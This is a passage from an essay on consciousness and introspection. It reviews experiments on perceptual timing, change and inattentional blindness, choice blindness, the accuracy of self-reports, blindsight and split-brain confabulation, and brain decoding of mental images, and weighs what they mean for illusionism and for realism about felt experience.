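A shift at 330 milliseconds combined with one at the start of the sequence but not with the much nearer one at 490 milliseconds, so closeness in time does not explain the result. Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues conclude that the brain collects information unconsciously in separate windows of up to 450 milliseconds, and that people perceive the contents of each window all at once when it ends. Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski (2016), in *Time Slices*, cite other evidence for such delays. When two small figures flash in the same place for a total of 60 milliseconds, people see only one merged figure, yet a magnetic pulse to the brain can still alter how the two combine up to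 400 milliseconds later.

In *Sequential neural dynamics underlie unconscious integration and conscious perception of visual stimuli*, Menétrey, Herzog and Pascucci (2026) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 18 people watching the streams. When one line was shifted, participants named the direction of the shift correctly 70 per cent of the time. With two opposite shifts, they scored 47 per cent, no better than guessing. But a computer classifier could detect from activity near the back of the head that a second shift had occurred, and when. A different pattern, over the centre and top of the head, distinguished correct reports from mistaken ones, starting about 460 to 570 milliseconds into the sequence. So the recordings contained traces of events that people could not report separately, followed by traces related to what they did report.

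Menétrey and colleagues interpret the change of pattern as a move from unconscious registration to a single conscious percept. They add that the change doesn't show when the percept occurs, because activity at a given moment need not be about that moment, and that the later pattern may reflect the decision about what to answer. Their interpretation is Stalinesque, and it rests on observers' inability to report the separate shifts. An Orwellian would expect the same inability, because on that account the observers experienced each shift but forgot it before they could report it.

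These experiments count against an inner theatre in which things appear as soon as they reach the brain and then stay unchanged. A believer in the theatre can reply that the show runs almost half a second late, but it would then come too late to guide much of what people do, since they can recognise things and begin to act on them well within that time.

### One place or one stage

Dennett's best-known slogan, that there is no place in the brain where it all comes together, is doubtful as a claim about anatomy. Thomson points out that several regions seem to receive signals from all the senses, including the basal ganglia deep in the brain, the reticular formation in the brain stem and perhaps some areas towards the front of the cortex. He doesn't claim that any of them is the seat of consciousness, and he reports that Dennett agreed in correspondence that the important claim was about function,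 not anatomy.

The functional claim is that no perception becomes conscious by arriving at a particular stage of processing in the brain, whether that stage is in one region or spread over many. Dennett thought that realists were committed to such a stage even when they denied it. In *The Message is: There is no Medium* (1993), he argued that anyone who believes in felt qualities must separate how things seem to the person from how they "seem" to her retina, and so needs some privileged medium in the brain that turns information into experience. The psychologist Bruce Mangan had openly accepted this and proposed that consciousness is a physical medium in the brain, without saying which tissue. Dennett was replying to critics including the philosopher Michael Tye, who had written that he knew of nobody who endorsed Cartesian materialism, and that believers in felt qualities are not committed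 to a single place in the brain where consciousness happens.

Tye seems to be right about place, since a state might be felt because of the pattern of activity it belongs to, wherever that activity occurs. The question of when the pattern begins is harder to avoid, but a realist can allow the answer to be vague. A party has no exact starting second, and two guests may reasonably disagree about whether the first toast came before it started, but the party still happened. Similarly, a realist can give up exact facts about very brief experiences and still hold that those experiences are real.

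Global workspace theory is the best-known scientific theory with a stage but no spectator. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed it in 1988, and the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache later developed it in detail. In this theory, many specialised networks work unconsciously in parallel. Information becomes conscious when attention amplifies it into a pattern of activity across much of the brain, which makes it simultaneously available for memory, evaluation, planning and deliberate action. The networks receive the information from one another, and none of them has to be conscious.

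In *Are we explaining consciousness yet?*, Dennett (2001) welcomed the theory and proposed to think of consciousness as "fame in the brain". His example was Jim, a first-time novelist who is about to appear on a magazine cover and a television show when an earthquake destroys San Francisco and takes all the attention. Jim had everything that normally makes a person famous, but he didn't become famous, because fame consists of the effects that follow. In the same way, Dennett held, wide availability is the conscious state itself and does not cause some further glow of experience. He admitted that real fame needs conscious admirers, which would bring the regress back, so he also spoke of "clout", the influence that one process has over others.

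Workspace theory reopens the question that Dennett wanted to close. If information becomes conscious by setting off a brain-wide pattern of activity, researchers can ask whether the two stationary spots set one off before the moving spot did. An early pattern that quickly gave way to another would support the Orwellian account. Dennett answered that it makes no more sense for information to be conscious for a few milliseconds, with none of the usual consequences, than for someone to be famous for a few minutes and leave no trace. His answer is persuasive if consciousness is a kind of influence, as it is in workspace theory. Block denies that it is, and a realist can accept the workspace mechanism as an account of access while holding that felt experience is something else.

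The brain evidence also doesn't fit the theory neatly. Researchers have often used the P300, a brain wave that resembles Menétrey and colleagues' later pattern, as a marker of information entering the workspace. But Menétrey and colleagues note that it is often missing when people consciously see something and don't have to report it, so it may have more to do with deciding and answering than with seeing.

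### How much people see

Experiments on change blindness cast doubt on people's general impression that they see a whole scene in detail and in colour. In a 1997 study, Ronald Rensink and colleagues alternated a photograph with an altered copy, showing each for about a quarter of a second with a brief blank in between. People often needed many alternations to find a large change, which they saw easily once they knew where to look. In 1998 Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin had an experimenter stop pedestrians on a campus to ask for directions. Two people then carried a door between the experimenter and the pedestrian, and a different experimenter took the first one's place behind it. Only 7 of the 15 pedestrians noticed the change.

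Simons and Christopher Chabris showed in 1999 that people can also miss something in full view. Viewers of a film counted the basketball passes made by players in white shirts. A woman in a gorilla suit walked through the game, visible for five seconds, and about half of the viewers said they had noticed nothing unusual. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness.

In 2020, Michael Cohen, Thomas Botch and Caroline Robertson tested colour perception by having people look around real-world scenes in a virtual reality headset that tracked their eyes. The headset kept colour around the point where a person was looking and removed it everywhere else. According to the review *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* (2026), some participants did not notice the missing colour even when less than five per cent of the display was in colour. Cohen and his colleagues reported that this was almost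 a third of the people in the most extreme condition.

These participants were certainly wrong about the display, but they may not have been wrong about their own experience. Their experience at the edges may have turned grey without their noticing, or may never have contained much colour. In either case, someone who would have said that the whole scene looked colourful was mistaken about how it looked to her. But the visual system may instead have filled in the missing colour from memory, so that the edges really did look colourful and she was wrong only about what the headset displayed. The review treats it as an open question how far the brain reconstructs what people see at the edges of vision. The same doubt applies to change blindness, because a person can see both photographs in full and fail to compare them.

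Block thinks that people experience more than they can report. His favourite evidence is a 1960 experiment in which George Sperling flashed three rows of four letters for a twentieth of a second. People usually said that they had seen all the letters, but could name only about four. When Sperling played a high, middle or low tone just after the letters had gone, to tell people which row to report, they could name about three of the four letters in that row. Since they did not know beforehand which row it would be, information about roughly nine of the twelve letters must still have been available when the tone sounded. On Block's reading, people experienced nearly all the letters in detail, and the limit of four applies to what they can hold on to and report.

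Sperling's result shows that the brain briefly holds the information, but not that the person experiences it. A person might see twelve letter-like shapes, only a few of them definite, until the tone directs attention to one row and sharpens it. The delayed effects found in Herzog's laboratory make this reading more plausible than it once seemed. Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues mention an experiment in which a cue presented up to 400 milliseconds after a stimulus still helped people to detect it. Dennett objected more generally that, to keep experience separate from access, Block has to posit experiences that people don't know they are having.

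Researchers have tried to strengthen Block's case by claiming that people can judge the variety of colours outside the focus of their attention without doing worse on their main task. *Color diversity judgments in peripheral vision* presents evidence that this does not hold at the edges of vision, where the argument about rich experience matters most.

### Saying no and still answering correctly

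Studies of unseen objects rely on a yes-or-no question about whether people noticed anything unusual, and people have reasons to be cautious about saying yes. They may doubt that what they glimpsed counts as unusual, or worry that they will look careless about counting the passes. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) examined this in five experiments with more than 25,000 people, each of whom was shown an unexpected object only once.

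In one of these experiments, people judged which arm of a briefly flashed cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line also appeared at one side. Of the 374 people in the analysis, 107 said they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers then told them about the line and asked which side it was on, guessing if necessary. Of this group, 63.6 per cent answered correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. In a larger version of the experiment, 204 people said they had noticed nothing and were highly confident of it, and as a group they also did better than chance.

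To measure caution, Nartker and colleagues also questioned people who had seen no extra object. They used signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell that something is there from how willing they are to say so. Let H be the share of people who say yes when there is an object, and F the share who say yes when there is none. The function z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Sensitivity is then z(H) − z(F), and bias is −½[z(H) + z(F)], where zero means no bias and a positive number means a tendency to say no. In the largest of the experiments with a moving object that stayed on the screen for five seconds, H was 0.71 and F was 0.073, which gives

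sensitivity = 0.55 − (−1.45) = 2.0

bias = −½(0.55 − 1.45) = 0.45.

So people could detect the object fairly well but leaned towards denying it.

The group scores are weak evidence about any one person, since the 63.6 per cent would also result if about 27 per cent of the deniers knew where the line was and the rest guessed. With the moving object, the deniers did better than chance on its colour and shape but not on which side it was on. Their sensitivity to colour was only 0.12, which corresponds to about 52 per cent correct for someone with no bias. Some of this may be unconscious processing. Nartker and colleagues favour the view that the deniers retained some faint awareness, but they call that claim tentative. One of the journal's reviewers called their conclusion "modest but important" and connected the result to poor ways of collecting reports after the event.

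This somewhat weakens the argument for illusion from the gorilla experiment. If viewers said no out of caution, many of them saw at least a little of the gorilla and were not mistaken about their own experience. The answer "nothing unusual" then depends on how much evidence a person needs before saying yes, as well as on what she saw. This possibility helps Block and other defenders of rich experience, though weak sensitivity to shape falls far short of a detailed inner picture.

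Frankish needs it to be a realistic possibility that people are mistaken about their experience. The evidence on timing and detail gives him some support, because it suggests that people can be wrong about the order of events in their experience and probably about how much it contains. But this evidence falls well short of establishing strong illusionism. A woman who learns that most of the virtual scene was grey has reason to revise her beliefs about the edges of her vision, but this discovery gives her no reason to doubt that the small patch in front of her looked red, or that its looking red had a felt quality.

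## Checks on what people report about their own minds

The people whose headsets removed most of the colour from a scene could find out that they were wrong about it, because the researchers knew what the headsets displayed. Reports about one's own mind are harder to check, since nobody else can look at what the person is describing. Psychologists therefore look for other evidence about the person's mind, for example by controlling what influences her choice or recording which picture she picks. They can then catch mistakes about causes (why she did something), about contents (what she thought, felt or pictured), or about whether she had an experience at all. Illusionists think people are mistaken about what is present in experience, so mistakes about causes are the least direct evidence for their view.

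### Reasons that sound right

Most of the classic evidence concerns people's reports about the causes of their own behavior. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) described a fake consumer survey in which 52 passers-by chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice, and virtually everyone denied that it could have mattered when interviewers asked about it directly.

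In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which could influence a later answer. Learning "ocean" with "moon", for example, made students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, learning the words raised the share of expected answers from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students still remembered the words, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

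People also said they were influenced by things that had no detectable effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The omission made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, yet 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it increased the emotional impact. Students who had not read it were shown it afterwards and predicted almost the same effect.

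Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgments by working out which causes would be plausible, much as an outsider would, rather than by observing the actual causes. These explanations are therefore right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, as when a man says he dislikes a stranger because the stranger just hit him.

This explains the results well, but it doesn't show that people can never observe their own reasoning. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that the other reasons people gave may have been partly true. They also allowed that people might do better if they were interrupted while deciding or trained to notice how they decide. *Telling Just What We Know (2025)*, a philosophical article about the stocking study, argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process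 with the process itself. A shopper might correctly report that she compared the feel of the fabrics without knowing that their order had influenced the comparison.

Nisbett and Wilson were much less sceptical about contents. They thought people know their current sensations and what they are attending to, and usually know more than observers about their own emotions and plans. But one experiment they reviewed, by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell, shows a mistake about contents. People who wrote an essay against their own opinion, believing they had freely chosen to, moved towards the view they had defended. When the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion as their old one. Like Chase with his coffee, they could not tell that anything had changed, but here the researchers could check against a record of their opinions from the week before.

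### Defending a choice one did not make

Nisbett and Wilson could usually show only that a group of people had given the wrong reasons, not that any one person had. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) used a card trick to check individuals' reports. An experimenter held up photographs of two women, and the participant pointed to the one she found more attractive. The experimenter then laid the photographs face down and slid one across, and the participant picked it up and explained her choice. On some trials, the experimenter used a hidden second card to give her the photograph of the woman she had rejected.

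Johansson and colleagues tested 120 people on 15 pairs of faces each and switched three of the pairs. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 switches at the time, or 13 per cent. Counting what they said in later interviews raised the figure to no more than 26 per cent. People missed switches between dissimilar faces as often as switches between similar ones. Independent raters found no difference in confidence, detail or emotional engagement between people's explanations of their real choices and of the switched ones. The researchers called the effect choice blindness. Of the people who missed every switch, 84 per cent believed they would have noticed one.

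Some explanations could not have been true. A participant who had chosen a photograph of a blonde woman, for example, might say she chose it for the dark hair of the woman in the photograph she was now holding. But other participants praised a smile while holding a photograph of a solemn woman, so they must have retained something of their original choice. The mistake concerns which face the person chose and why, not necessarily what she is now seeing or feeling. She may well like the dark hair in front of her and be wrong only in thinking that it explains a choice she made a few seconds earlier.

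As with the unseen gorilla, some participants may have noticed but kept quiet. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that the interviews had ruled this out. But according to the experiment's published supplement, a forced choice would probably have revealed more detections than waiting for people to speak up, and most people would spot the switches if they knew to look for them. In a thesis at Lund University, Vogel found that participants still sometimes missed false feedback after being told to look for it.

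The trick also works on taste. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) describes shoppers who chose between two jams or two teas, then sampled their choice again and explained it. The researchers had secretly switched the containers, and the shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half. Dennett's coffee tasters had to compare flavours across six years, whereas these shoppers had tasted both options moments before. They may still have tasted each mouthful accurately but failed to compare the two, so the result counts against their memory of a taste more than their awareness of it.

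Better questioning helps people to notice the switch. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013), Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues repeated the experiment on faces with 30 students, but interviewed each of them at length about one of the three switched choices. The interviewer helped the student to relive the moment of choosing, asking what she had looked at first and what happened next, but never why. The photograph stayed face down until the interview was over. Students detected 20 of 25 switches (80 per cent) after these interviews, compared with 16 of 48 (33 per cent) without them. The gap is wider for the clearest detections, in which the student noticed at once or promptly identified the odd photograph afterwards, with 17 after an interview and 9 without one.

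Petitmengin and colleagues concluded that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware of it through particular mental acts, with skilled help. The experiment supports a more modest conclusion, because a student could notice the switch just by remembering the face, without knowing why she had chosen it, and an interview of 17 to 45 minutes gave her a lot of practice at remembering. The interviewer also knew which photographs were switched. Petitmengin and colleagues defended this by pointing out that the recorded questions never suggested anything about the faces, but the interviewer's tone of voice could still have made a student suspicious.

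### Knowing how one chose

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether people know how they make decisions. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, which differed in nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. They then said how much weight they had given each feature. To check these reports, the researchers estimated the real weights by fitting mathematical models to each person's choices.

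The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another (1 would be a perfect match), but 0.57 when people chose between films. About half of the participants in the studies of homes had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but the correlations without them were still 0.75 and 0.82. When Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision researchers to predict the result for homes, the average guess was 0.44.

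People might have remembered their choices and inferred their weights from them, as an outsider could. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers' correlations were lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so participants seem to have known something that observers could not learn from the choices. But participants' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the researchers' measures of personality or ability explained why.

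These results narrow Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion more than they contradict it. The features were listed on a screen, and the researchers told participants at the start to notice how they were choosing. In Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study, by contrast, the influence was a stocking's position on the table, which nobody treats as a reason to buy it. People seem able to report considerations they deliberately weigh much better than influences they never thought of as considerations.

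### What the beeper catches

Reports about what someone was thinking pose a different problem, because no hidden card or fitted model can be used to check them. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt tries to improve the reports themselves. In his method, Descriptive Experience Sampling, people carry a device that beeps at random moments as they go about their day, and at each beep they note what they were experiencing just before it sounded. As Hurlburt, Heavey and Kelsey (2013) describe in *Toward a Phenomenology of Inner Speaking*, a participant collects about six moments in a day and discusses each of them with the investigators within 24 hours. Participants repeat this on several further days, typically three to eight, because Hurlburt thinks that people have to learn how to describe their experience.

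One participant was driving past a Thai restaurant she had never noticed before, and at the beep she was silently exclaiming "Thai food!" in her own enthusiastic voice. Other reports change under questioning. On the first day, a participant often begins by claiming that she was saying something to herself. When the interviewer asks for the exact words, she says instead that she was "thinking" it, then describes what she might have been thinking, and finally admits that she does not know. Hurlburt and colleagues do not conclude that she had no inner speech at that moment. They treat the first day as practice, but they suspect that a questionnaire would have recorded her first answer as inner speech.

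In a 2008 study of 30 students, Christopher Heavey and Hurlburt found inner speech in about a quarter of the sampled moments, although many people believe that they talk to themselves almost constantly. The frequency varied widely between people. Inner images, feelings, sensory awareness and thoughts without words or images were each about as common as inner speech. *Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics* (Hurlburt, Heavey and colleagues, 2021) reports that questionnaires gave frequencies two to four times as high as beeper sampling did. The largest discrepancy is in how often people inwardly speak the text as they read. Readers reported doing so about 59 per cent of the time in a study by Alan Moore and Eric Schwitzgebel, which Hurlburt (2018) discusses, whereas Hurlburt's own group had found about 3 per cent.

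At least one of these methods must be badly wrong, unless the two groups of readers meant different things by inner speech. The beeper removes some sources of error, since people do not choose the moment or estimate an average over weeks. But the interviews could introduce other errors, because participants who cannot produce exact words may learn to stop reporting inner speech. Nobody has an independent record of what the readers were saying to themselves. The discrepancy is therefore strong evidence that people's general beliefs about their inner lives are unreliable, but weaker evidence about which description is accurate.

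### Errors about experience as it happens

Schwitzgebel thinks people are wrong about more than generalisations. In "The Unreliability of Naive Introspection" (2008) he argues that they make gross mistakes about their current conscious experience, even when they attend carefully and have time to reflect. He asks readers whether an emotion such as joy is anything more than a set of bodily feelings, how much of their visual field is clear at once, and whether conscious thought has a feel of its own apart from inner speech and images. People confidently give opposite answers to each question, and many cannot decide.

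Schwitzgebel finds it hard to believe that people's experiences differ as much as their reports do, because he sees no comparable differences in their behaviour or bodies. If their experiences are alike, many people must be wrong about an obvious feature of them, and they cannot tell who is wrong by attending carefully. He thinks philosophers have missed this because they test introspection on easy cases, such as a sharp pain or a bright colour in the centre of vision.

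The weak step in Schwitzgebel's argument is the inference from disagreement to error. People's inner lives do differ, sometimes drastically, and some people have no mental images. People may also use a word such as "clear" differently while agreeing about what they experience. Hurlburt would add that Schwitzgebel's subjects are untrained, like Hurlburt's own on their first day. The two tested their disagreement in *Describing Inner Experience?* (2007) by interviewing a young woman about moments picked out by a beeper, and at the end they still disagreed about how far to believe her. Bitbol and Petitmengin (2013), in *On the possibility and reality of introspection*, suggest that optimists and sceptics may not contradict each other, because they expect different things of introspection. This doesn't hold if both sides want to know whether a particular thought contained words. Schwitzgebel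 has good grounds for doubting reports about the subtler features of experience, but his argument concerns what experience is like and assumes that there is some experience to be wrong about.

Researchers can measure how reliable introspection is. In 2010 Stephen Fleming and colleagues had 32 people make difficult visual judgments and rate their confidence in each one. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone got about 71 per cent right. In this kind of experiment, high confidence in a correct answer counts as a hit, and high confidence in a wrong answer counts as a false alarm. Some people's confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones much better than other people's did, even though their scores were about the same. Because the method compares confidence with whether the answer was correct, it measures how well people judge their own performance.

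The philosopher Jorge Morales extends the idea to experience in "Introspection Is Signal Detection". He proposes that an experience produces an internal signal, which is stronger when the experience is more intense, and that random noise is added to it. The person reports the experience if the total passes some threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bad headache raises the signal by three standard deviations of the noise, and that the threshold is halfway between the average totals with and without the headache. The person will then report 93 per cent of their bad headaches, and will report one on 7 per cent of the occasions when they have none. If a faint headache raises the signal by only one standard deviation, and the threshold is again halfway, the figures are 69 and 31 per cent. This would explain why people seem reliable about strong pains but very unreliable about the texture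 of their thoughts.

To count hits and false alarms, however, a researcher must know when the experience was present. She can make a reasonable guess with headaches, but not with felt qualities in general. Realists think every conscious experience has felt qualities and illusionists think none does, so neither side can offer experiences with and without them to compare. Detection experiments can show how well people tell their mental states apart, and both sides can accept the results.

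### Patients who are wrong about seeing

Patients with Anton's syndrome are blind, usually because of damage to the visual areas on both sides of the brain, but insist that they can see. They describe rooms and faces incorrectly, walk into furniture and blame the poor light or their glasses. Vision tests provide an independent check on their reports. If these patients have no visual experience, they are wrong about having it, and theirs is the closest real case to the mistake that illusionists attribute to everyone. But some of them may have vivid mental images that they mistake for sight, in which case they do have experiences and are wrong about the cause.

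Anton's syndrome makes it easier to believe that someone could be sincerely and completely wrong about having a kind of experience, but it doesn't show that healthy people could be. The brain damage may also disrupt the patient's ability to monitor her own vision, and doctors recognise her mistake partly by comparing her with people who can see. Illusionists can't make a similar comparison, because they think nobody has the felt qualities in question.

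In blindsight, people seem to detect more than they report seeing. In 1974 Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues reported on a patient known as D.B., who had lost the sight in most of the left half of his visual field after surgeons removed part of his visual cortex. He said he saw nothing there, but when the researchers persuaded him to guess, he could point to lights and tell an X from an O far better than chance. He was surprised to learn how well he had done.

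Weiskrantz believed D.B. was right that he had no visual experience and wrong only about how much visual information his brain could use. The philosopher Ian Phillips argues instead that people with blindsight have very degraded conscious vision, which they are reluctant to call seeing. If so, they are wrong, or at least overcautious, when they deny having visual experience. The same uncertainty applies to the people who said they had seen no red line but could often tell which side it was on. Accurate guesses alone cannot settle either case, because both interpretations predict them.

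Split-brain patients make mistakes about the causes of their own actions. In the 1970s Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient called P.S. two pictures at once, so that his left hemisphere saw a chicken's claw and his right hemisphere saw a snowy scene. Asked to point to related pictures, he chose a chicken with his right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, and a shovel with his left. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had no access to the snowy scene. P.S. explained without hesitation that the chicken went with the claw and that one needs a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

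The patient was right that he had seen a claw and pointed to a shovel. He invented only the link between them, not an experience, and did not seem to notice that he was guessing. This shows that the brain can produce a fluent explanation without access to the real cause, but not that people with intact brains always explain themselves this way, because the surgery had removed the connection through which his left hemisphere might have learned about the snow.

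### Is there anything to report?

Chater draws the strongest conclusion from this evidence. In *The Mind is Flat* he denies that there are hidden depths behind people's emotions, as well as behind their reasons. On his view, joy and anger do not well up from within, and a person works out what she is feeling from her situation and from ambiguous signals in her body. Chater, in *Introspection is an illusion created by the brain*, a later essay, puts the point about beliefs and desires more bluntly: there are no stable ones inside people to observe, and the mind makes up explanations as fast as anyone asks for them. His main evidence is choice blindness, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

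1. People explain choices they did not make as fluently and confidently as choices they did make.
2. If they explained their choices by looking inside themselves for the real reasons, the two sorts of explanation would be very different.
3. So people invent their explanations in both cases.
4. The best explanation of this is that there are no stable beliefs and motives for them to find.

Step 2 is stronger than the evidence allows. Some people in the experiment on faces did describe the woman they had originally chosen, and a person might use introspection in ordinary cases but invent an answer when a trick leaves her with nothing to find. The results of Morris and colleagues suggest that people can sometimes report their real reasons. *People confabulate with high confidence*, a 2021 article, links confident invention to decisions with weak internal support. That fits the view that people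 sometimes introspect and sometimes invent, and that they invent most freely when they had little reason to prefer one option.

The move to step 4 is a bigger leap. Even if people invent every explanation, something stable may still lie behind what they do. Someone who has spent every holiday by the sea for twenty years may never have asked herself why. If a friend asks, she will make up an answer on the spot, but her preference for the sea existed before the question and may well shape the answer. Morris and colleagues could match reports with estimated weights only because each person's choices followed a fairly consistent pattern. People may have settled on their preferences during the task, but those preferences lasted long enough to guide a hundred choices and a report.

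Chater's own theory needs lasting mental states of some kind. Blackmore and Troscianko, who admired his attack on hidden depths, complained that he brings them back in the second half of his book. There he compares thoughts to drops of water running down to the sea, each cutting its channel a little deeper. If past thoughts shape later ones in this way, a person has lasting states that influence what she improvises, whether or not she can inspect them. Chater can answer that these channels are not beliefs. But if Dennett was right about belief, having one requires only a stable pattern in what someone says and does.

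Blackmore and Troscianko also doubt Chater's claim that people can have only one thought at a time, with no unconscious thinking in the background. Blackmore was counting her steps on a moorland walk and wondering whether two thoughts can occur at once when she realised that the tune of "The Holly and the Ivy" seemed to have been in her head for some time. She had passed a large holly tree some minutes before. Chater could say that she invented the tune's history when she noticed it, and she can't refute him from her own report. She and Troscianko concede that nobody can yet watch individual thoughts come and go.

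The part of Chater's thesis that survives is a plausible claim about motives, and it limits the correspondence claim. Before a person is asked why he takes the train, his brain may not contain the stored answer "because of carbon emissions", even if it is already disposed to produce that answer. A scanner that looked for the stored sentence would then find nothing, although one that could read the disposition might predict what he will say. By contrast, someone picturing a red apple is describing what is happening now, which she does not need to have stored beforehand. Chater's examples of invented reasons leave open whether something in her brain at that moment matches the apple she describes.

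## Brain recordings of mental images and inner speech

Researchers can scan the brain of someone picturing a red apple and look for a state that matches her report. Psychologists argued about what such a state would be like long before anyone could look for it. Their argument is relevant because it is easy to confuse the claim that the brain contains no pictures with the claim that it contains nothing matching the report.

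### Pictures or descriptions

After Shepard and Metzler's experiments on rotating figures in the mind, Stephen Kosslyn found a similar effect with maps. In 1978 he, Thomas Ball and Brian Reiser had people memorise a map of a fictional island. They pictured the map, fixed their attention on one landmark, and pressed a button when it reached another. They took longer when the landmarks were further apart. Kosslyn concluded that mental images have something like a spatial layout, in which parts of the image stand for parts of the thing imagined. Ceja (2023) mentions the related result that people are slower to imagine things further from the centre of their view.

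Zenon Pylyshyn thought these experiments showed only what people know about seeing. People know that it takes longer to look from one end of a map to the other than between neighbouring villages. When they imagine scanning a map, he argued, they simulate what scanning a real one would be like, including how long it would take, and they can do this without an inner map. He found that when people judged the compass direction from one place to another on a memorised map, without being told to scan it, distance made no difference to how long they took.

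Ronald Finke and Steven Pinker replied with a task whose instructions did not mention scanning. They showed people dots, removed them, then showed an arrow and asked whether it pointed at a place where a dot had been. People still took longer when the dot had been further from the arrow. This makes it less likely that the participants were acting out what they thought the experimenters wanted, though they may still have chosen to simulate looking along the arrow.

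*A rat in the sewer*, a study of imagery and object recognition, explains that Pylyshyn accepted that people experience mental images but denied that the brain stores the information as a picture. He thought it stored something more like sentences. *Beyond self-report* describes a related objection, that people build their images from information they already have, so an image can't tell them anything new. But the form of the information can matter. To work out how many windows their home has, many people picture each room and count, even though they already had the information they needed.

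Both men could accept that there was a matching state, so their dispute was about its format. A coded description of the apple would satisfy the correspondence claim as well as a picture would.

### A ball with no colour

Many people who imagine a person walking up to a table and knocking a ball off it find, when asked, that they never gave the ball a colour, although a photograph of the scene would show one. Bigelow, McCoy and Ullman (2023), in *Non-commitment in mental imagery*, tested this in five studies with more than 1,800 people and found that most left basic features of their images undecided. According to Scientific American's *Images in the Mind's Eye Are Quick Sketches*, the researchers asked about nine details, and 78 per cent of participants had not pictured at least two of them. People usually pictured the size of the ball and the shape of the table, but often left out the person's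 height and hair colour.

Philosophers had long used similar cases against inner pictures, such as asking how many stripes an imagined tiger has. Kosslyn answered that a person looking at a real tiger can be unsure of that too. Ullman (2023), in *The Mind's Lazy Eye*, notes that most features discussed in that debate, such as the number of dots on a ceiling, can also be unclear in real seeing. The colour of a ball, however, is obvious to anyone who looks at it. A follow-up study, *Non-commitment in mental imagery is distinct from perceptual inattention*, distinguishes the effect from the failure to notice things in a real scene, as when people miss the gorilla in the well-known attention experiment.

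These results are easier to explain if mental images resemble descriptions, since a sentence can mention a ball without mentioning its colour. Someone who thinks they resemble pictures can reply that a pencil sketch leaves out colour too. A table with no particular shape is harder to sketch, although a brain might hold a sketch with blank areas.

When the researchers asked people in the last experiment to describe the same details, they described them all richly. They may have pictured the scene again and added what was missing or, as Scientific American puts it, just made it up. This is the best evidence that people sometimes invent parts of an image while they report it. A recording of a participant's brain before the question might contain nothing about the colour of the ball, even if she then said it was red. But her brain activity could still have matched the rest of her report. When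 people said they had not given the ball a colour, a recording with no trace of colour would have matched their report.

### How to read an imagined picture

Vague and shifting images are also hard to detect in the brain. *Uncovering the Role of the Early Visual Cortex in Visual Mental Imagery*, a review, asks readers to imagine a tree and consider whether its branches stay in the same place from one moment to the next. Cells in the early visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, are very sensitive to such details. Researchers therefore usually ask people to imagine simple shapes or pictures they have memorised. Most studies then go roughly as follows:

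1. A person lies in a scanner and looks at hundreds or thousands of pictures. The scanner uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. These changes follow the activity of nerve cells by a few seconds.
2. A computer program converts each picture into a list of numbers, called its features. Some features describe details, such as the strength of upright edges in one corner. Others come from a neural network and are similar for pictures with similar contents.
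3. The researchers find a formula that predicts the features from the person's brain activity.
4. The person imagines a picture while looking at a blank space, and the researchers apply the same formula to the new activity.
5. They compare the predicted features with those of several candidate pictures and choose the closest. If there are 100 candidates, someone who guesses will be right 1 per cent of the time.

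The formula in step 3 is usually a weighted sum. If X is the table of voxel activity and y holds the true values of a feature, the researchers look for weights w and a constant b that minimise

‖Xw + b − y‖² + λ‖w‖².

The first part measures how badly the formula predicts the features of the pictures the person saw. The second part penalises large weights, which discourages the formula from fitting random noise, and λ controls the size of this penalty. Step 4 is the important test because the researchers have fitted the formula only to data from seeing. If it also works on imagined pictures, imagining something must produce brain activity partly like that produced by seeing it.

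Naselaris, Olman and colleagues (2015), in *A voxel-wise encoding model for early visual areas decodes mental images*, used scans of people looking at photographs to predict the activity of each voxel from simple visual features, such as the position and orientation of edges. Their participants then imagined works of art they had memorised. The researchers could pick out the imagined artwork from among thousands of randomly selected images by finding the one whose predicted activity best matched the recording. They did better with voxels that responded more strongly to simple visual features, so these features must have contributed to the result. In a review published the same year, Pearson, Naselaris and colleagues reported that the accuracy was lower than for pictures people were looking at but well above chance. They also reported that, of at least 20 studies between 1993 and 2010 that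 measured only the overall amount of activity in early visual areas during imagery, slightly more found an increase than found none.

Later researchers moved from choosing among pictures to generating new ones. *Deep image reconstruction from human brain activity* (2019) produced recognisable versions of some simple shapes people had imagined, and human judges matched them to the right shape 83.2 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. The method did not reconstruct imagined photographs well.

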